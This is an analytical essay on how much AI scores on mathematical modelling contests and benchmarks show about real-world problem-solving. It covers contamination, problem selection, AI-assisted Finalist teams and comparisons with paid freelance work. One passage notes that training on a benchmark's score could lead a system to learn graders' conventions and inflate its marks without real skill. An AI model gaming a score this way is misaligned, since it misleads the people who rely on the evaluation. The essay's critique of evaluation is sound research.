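Researchers want to know what else a system with a high contest score can do. A score's validity is how well it supports a particular claim, so the same score can be good evidence for one claim and useless for another. An answer of 1.246 metres per second on the dragon-dance problem is good evidence that a system can find the peak of a curve. It is weak evidence that the system could plan tourism in Juneau, and no evidence that it could persuade the town's council to adopt the plan.

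In their PMCM study, Liu and colleagues call modelling contests a natural test of whether language models can do this kind of work from end to end at an expert's level. Getting from one good mark to that conclusion takes four steps:

1. Graders gave this report a high mark, and it deserved one.
2. The system that wrote it would do well on other contest problems.
3. It would do so without human help.
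4. It could carry real problems from start to finish.

Each claim can be false even if the ones above it are true. Someone who is 80% sure of each claim, assuming the ones above it are true, should be only 41% sure that all four are true (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

How well a score reflects a report's quality depends on the grading. Under MM-Bench's general rubric, most reports in the PMCM study scored between about 6.5 and 8.5, including some with clear failures at particular stages, so an 8 on that scale is weak evidence of quality. A Finalist award is stronger evidence, because several judges have compared the paper with its rivals.

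### Which problems count

One good mark may be luck, so the claim about other contest problems needs marks on many of them, and the selection should not favour the system. Qian and colleagues started with more than 100 problems. GPT-4o rated each one for data accessibility, modelling difficulty and image clarity. The researchers then picked by hand the 68 they considered feasible for a language model.

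Selecting problems this way is sensible, since a program can't go out and measure a river. But the score then covers only problems already found suitable for the system. Qian and colleagues' best system averaged 82.42 on the 68 problems. If the original pool held exactly 100 problems and the system scored zero on the other 32, its average over the whole pool would be about 56. That is the worst case, so the real figure would probably be higher. The 68 problems also include 24 from contests for schools, so the average does not describe undergraduate work alone.

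MM-Bench keeps its policy problems, but Liu and colleagues report that MM-Agent goes straight to recommendations on them without writing any code. An average score over all the problems therefore mixes tasks that include computation with tasks that are closer to essays.

### Winning papers in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, could also undermine the claim about other problems. COMAP's *MCM/ICM 2025 Winners and Results* page offers unabridged versions of all 43 of that year's Outstanding papers.

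Learning from old papers is fair. COMAP encourages students to read them, and a system that has learned from hundreds of reports how to justify an assumption can use that skill on a new problem. The score becomes misleading when the system has already read a solution to the problem it is being tested on.

Qian and colleagues gave their agents web search, so an agent could also find a published solution during the test unless something blocked it. Wu and colleagues switched off the internet, but their problems date from 2023 to 2025 and they ran their tests in late 2026. By then, solutions had been public for at least a year and could have been in the training data.

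Liu and colleagues checked MM-Bench for contamination by scoring the 2025 problems separately, because their models had not been trained on solutions to those problems. The table gives the GPT-4o judge's average scores, with the miscopied figure for MM-Agent corrected.

| | 2021–2024 problems | 2025 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Human papers | 7.91 | 8.02 |
| GPT-4o alone | 6.28 | 6.50 |
| MM-Agent with GPT-4o | 8.47 | 8.38 |
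| MM-Agent with DeepSeek-R1 | 8.85 | 8.92 |

The systems did not do clearly worse in 2025, which suggests that memorised papers had not raised their earlier scores much. But the 2025 contest had only six problems, and a judge who marks under four general headings might hardly notice whether a system had remembered a result or worked it out. Liu and colleagues say they cannot vouch for future models and recommend adding new problems regularly.

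Altering an old problem would be a more sensitive check. In the dragon-dance problem, for example, researchers could change the shape of the turn, which would change the highest safe speed. A system that had solved the original properly should also solve the new version, but one that had memorised the answer would probably give the old speed or one close to it.

New problems are the best protection against a model having read the solutions. The next MCM/ICM runs from 28 January to 1 February 2027, according to COMAP, so its problems will be new to any model released before then. But each contest has only six problems, which would make comparisons between models less precise. GPT-6 Astra's lead over DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had a standard error of about 4 points on Wu and colleagues' 18 problems. With six problems, the standard error would be about 7 points. Researchers would also have to wait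 for award-winning papers to compare with, since COMAP announced the 2026 results more than three months after the contest.

A developer can also raise scores by training on the scoring method, and Wu and colleagues recommend using their benchmark's score as a reward in training. A system trained this way might learn to check its units and respect constraints, as they intend. It might also learn to guess which scales and conventions Outstanding papers tend to use, which would raise its score without making it better at problems that have no such papers.

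### The two Finalist teams

The claim that a system can do well without human help has the least evidence. The closest thing to an assessment by official judges is from the 2025 MCM/ICM, where two undergraduate teams that used MM-Agent became Finalists. Liu and colleagues report that this placed them in the top 2.0% of 27,456 teams, or roughly the top 550.

Their preprint calls MM-Agent a "modeling copilot" and does not say what the students did themselves. The award would be strong evidence of what MM-Agent can do if the students only lightly edited a report it had written, but almost no evidence if they took one idea from it and did everything else.

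COMAP may have records that show how much of the two teams' modelling came from the system. In *Use of Large Language Models and Generative AI Tools in COMAP Contests*, COMAP (2025) tells teams to name each AI tool and its purpose, and to append the exact wording of their queries and the complete output. If the two teams followed this rule, somebody could compare the appended output with their papers.

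The preprint also does not report how many teams used MM-Agent. This matters because if enough teams try a tool, some will become Finalists even if it is useless. The table gives the chance that at least two teams would become Finalists if MM-Agent made no difference and the teams' results were independent. The last column is for teams that are already stronger than average.

| Teams using MM-Agent | If 2% of such teams normally become Finalists | If 6% do |
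|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 10 | 1.6% | 12% |
| 20 | 6% | 34% |
| 50 | 26% | 81% |

If only two teams used it, the result is impressive. If 50 did, it is unremarkable.

The right base rate depends on who the students were. BNBU (2025), a Chinese university, entered 190 teams in the same contest and had one Outstanding paper and two Finalists, or 1.6% of its teams. South China Agricultural University had one Outstanding paper from 24 teams, or 4%, according to UCD's *GDIC Students Won the Special Prize* (2025). UM-SJTU JI, an institute run jointly by the University of Michigan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University, lists two Finalists among 35 awards, or 6%. These figures are probably too high, because universities are more likely to publicise their good years. But they suggest that a 6% chance is realistic for a strong group of students, and students who volunteer to try a research tool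 may well be keener than most.

A randomised trial would remove this problem. Researchers would recruit willing teams, give the tool to half of them at random and compare the awards. They would need about 1,140 teams in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 2% to 4% in the share of Finalists. They could use far fewer if COMAP shared the judges' scores, because every paper would then add information, not just the few near the top.

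### Human papers that are partly AI work

COMAP advises caution about using AI to choose and build models, write code, interpret results or draw conclusions, but it forbids none of these uses. A later version of its policy, *Use of AI Tools in COMAP Contests* (COMAP, 2025), extended the rules to mathematics and translation software. A declaration of AI use can now mean anything from a translated paper to a machine-built model, so counting declarations would not show how much of the modelling students still do.

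Awards are relative to that year's field, so if AI improves most teams' papers, the human baseline rises and a system has to get better every year to earn the same award.

Researchers also face a trade-off when choosing problems. Papers from the 2010s are almost certainly human work, but current models may have read them. Using new problems avoids memorisation, though the human papers on them may contain a good deal of AI work. Wu and colleagues used recent contests because older problems date from before capable language models, so some of the Outstanding papers in their panel may have been written with some help from the kind of system they are testing. A clean comparison would need students to solve new problems under supervision, without AI.

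### Fifteen minutes and four days

If three students each work 10 hours a day for four days, together they spend 120 hours on their problem, about 480 times as long as MM-Agent took with GPT-4o. At $10 an hour, their time would be worth $1,200, enough to pay for more than 1,300 runs of MM-Agent at $0.88 each.

But the Finalist awards went to papers by students who had up to four days to work on them, not to the reports that MM-Agent produced cheaply in 15 minutes. Contest judges never saw those reports, which scored higher than human papers only in GPT-4o's grading. So there is no evidence that a 15-minute run of MM-Agent can replace the students' work.

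Cheap attempts are most useful when someone can reliably pick out the best one. On a fixed-answer problem whose answer is easy to check, 1,300 attempts could be very valuable. But an expert who spent only 10 minutes reading each of 1,300 modelling reports would need more than 200 hours, longer than the students needed to write their paper.

### No unaided entry

No one appears to have published a result in which official modelling judges graded an AI system's unaided entry without knowing its source. Mathematicians have come closer with proofs. Nature reports that First Proof's organisers could not check whether people had helped the models in the first round, and that they ran the models themselves in the second. At the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, companies got the problems only after the human contestants had finished, and the organisers graded the companies' solutions. One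 of the companies, Xiaohongshu, said that the test strictly prohibited human intervention, according to GMA Network.

Modelling judges may have graded machine-written papers without knowing it. AutoMCM, a program its developer offered for the 2026 contest, is meant to turn a problem's PDF into a ready-to-submit paper, and it searches past solutions to do so. The developer's page lists no contest results. COMAP says it will act against any undisclosed AI use it identifies, but a paper that no judge suspected would appear in the results as the work of students.

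COMAP could run the missing test cheaply. It would give a system the six new problems, leave it to work alone for the same 99 hours, and mix ten of its reports on each problem with the human entries under ordinary control numbers. Two triage readings of all 60 reports would cost $1,200 at $10 a reading, and the later rounds would add to that. If the reports were about as good as the human papers, around five would finish as Meritorious or better, based on the results for the Moon colony problem. The judges would need to know in advance that a few of their papers might come from a machine, but not which ones.

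### Help that comes with the problem

Even if nobody edits a system's report, people may have done part of the work in advance. Some of this help is fair, and a reasonable test is whether they could have prepared it before seeing the problem. MM-Agent's library of 98 methods passes this test because it is much like a student's textbook.

The PMCM study does not test whether a system can divide a problem into subtasks, because every system wrote its report from the same subtasks. A language model proposed the subtasks for each problem and experts refined them. One of the radar subtasks is to convert all the measurements to a single coordinate system, carry their uncertainty through the conversion, account for radars that report at different times, mark the outliers and produce a list in time order. A student team would have to work out most of this plan for itself.

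The experts' subtasks may have widened the fall in scores from early to late stages, which is the study's main finding. The systems scored best at identifying and formulating the problem, where the subtasks would have helped them most, and they might have done worse at these stages if they had had to divide the problem themselves.

Wu and colleagues' answer template also fails the test, because the name of a field in it can reveal the idea behind a solution. MM-Bench gives systems less help. GPT-4o sorted each problem into background, requirements and data descriptions, and the researchers corrected the result by hand. Separating the background from the task is part of problem identification, so a system that starts from this version has slightly less to do than a contest team.

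### What contests leave out

A system that wrote Outstanding papers on new problems without help would have done everything the contest requires of students, but real problems often require more.

In a real version of the forest-fire problem, someone would have to find out how long a crew takes to reach each fire and how much it achieves there. Contest teams get their data from the organisers or published sources, and Qian and colleagues left out problems that needed physical measurement.

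A real client can also answer questions. When teams ask for clarification during COMAP's high-school contest, COMAP mostly replies that the question is open-ended and the answer depends on the team's own assumptions. A fire chief asked whether crews can move between fires would just say yes or no. The contest gives credit for a well-defended assumption where a good consultant would ask the client. A system that never asks questions could therefore do badly at work despite very good contest results.

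Nobody acts on a contest paper, either. The dragon-dance team's plan won an award even though it broke the speed limit, a mistake that a rehearsal with a speed gun would have exposed in minutes. Real work can be easier than a contest in this respect, because failures show up while there is still time to correct them. It can also be much less forgiving, since an error in a real evacuation plan might kill people.

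Human teams face the same limits, and a Finalist award does not prove that a student could run a project for a fire department. But a student who can write such a report can usually also ask a client sensible questions, notice when the client has changed her mind and remember what they agreed earlier in the week. Employers can mostly assume that people have these abilities, but not that language models do, since a model can do worse on an easy contest such as Kangaroo than on the harder AIME. We can therefore infer less about a system from the same award than we can about a student.

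Liu and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem in the PMCM study. They write that their stages and criteria may not transfer to fields where problems have a different structure or people check results differently.

### Paid projects and unpublished research

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested directly whether AI agents can do real work by giving them freelance projects that clients had paid for. The index is the share of projects on which the agent's result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5%, or one project in 40.

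The best agents on the index matched professionals only one time in 40, which casts doubt on what the contest scores of the time showed. Five months earlier, Liu and colleagues had reported that MM-Agent outscored award-winning human papers, with GPT-4o as the judge. The index covers different work, so the two results do not contradict each other. But if outscoring those papers had meant that a system could solve real problems from start to finish, the best agents should have matched professionals far more often.

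Agents have improved a lot since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reports 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 still fell below the professional's standard on more than half of the projects. The gap to human level is smaller than that shortfall, though, because a second professional would not match the first on every project either.

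It is not yet known whether contest scores predict results on the index. GPT-6 Astra came just ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 in Wu and colleagues' benchmark, but on the index it scored about half as much as Fable 5.2. This might mean the benchmark misses something that matters in paid work, or just that Fable 5.2 is much better than Fable 5.1. Running all seven of Wu and colleagues' systems on the index would be a good test. Similar rankings would give some reason to trust a contest score as a guide to paid work.

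Research is another kind of open-ended work that people can judge. Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on two unpublished research questions in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results.

These judges knew their questions far better than a triage judge knows a contest topic such as space elevators, and the agents could not have memorised published answers. But there were only two projects, and researchers may be harder on a rival answer to their own question than an outsider would be. The result still fits the pattern in Fu and colleagues' optimisation problems, where agents wrote code that matched their mathematical models but often chose the wrong model. An agent that can do all the engineering may still not produce research that an expert would accept.

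### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a benchmark that reduces a modelling problem to numbers a program can check will tend to overstate how well systems handle the rest of the problem.

GPT-6 Astra's results are the simplest evidence for a gap between doing well on fixed-answer benchmarks and solving problems from start to finish. It scored about 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, where software marks the answers, but about 21% on the Remote Labor Index. The two rejected research projects also suggest this gap.

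It is harder to show that the gap is growing. The difference between the best score on Tier 4 and the best score on the index grew from about 2.5 points when the two tests launched in 2025 to 56 in the autumn of 2026, but a point on one test is not equivalent to a point on the other. The best Tier 4 score is also almost at the maximum, so any progress on the index will shrink the difference. The sixteenfold rise on the index in 13 months also gives little sign that open-ended work has stalled.

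Modelling contests allow a comparison within one field. With the tennis problem excluded, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.4 points lower on the MCM problems than on the more determinate CUMCM problems, and the older GPT-5.5 scored 36.0 points lower. The gap was nearly the same for both models, although an unknown part of it in each case comes from disagreement among the reference papers. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of older models, those that did well on fixed-answer questions mostly did well on open-ended tasks too. This is also evidence against a sharp division between the two abilities.

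A task whose result is easier to check can also be harder to do. GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of the Erdős problems, far less than the share of freelance projects on which it matched professionals. Comparing FrontierMath with freelance work therefore doesn't separate how easily a result can be checked from how difficult the task is. To separate them, researchers would need to follow pairs of tasks through several generations of models, where both tasks take a professional about equally long but only one has a checkable result.
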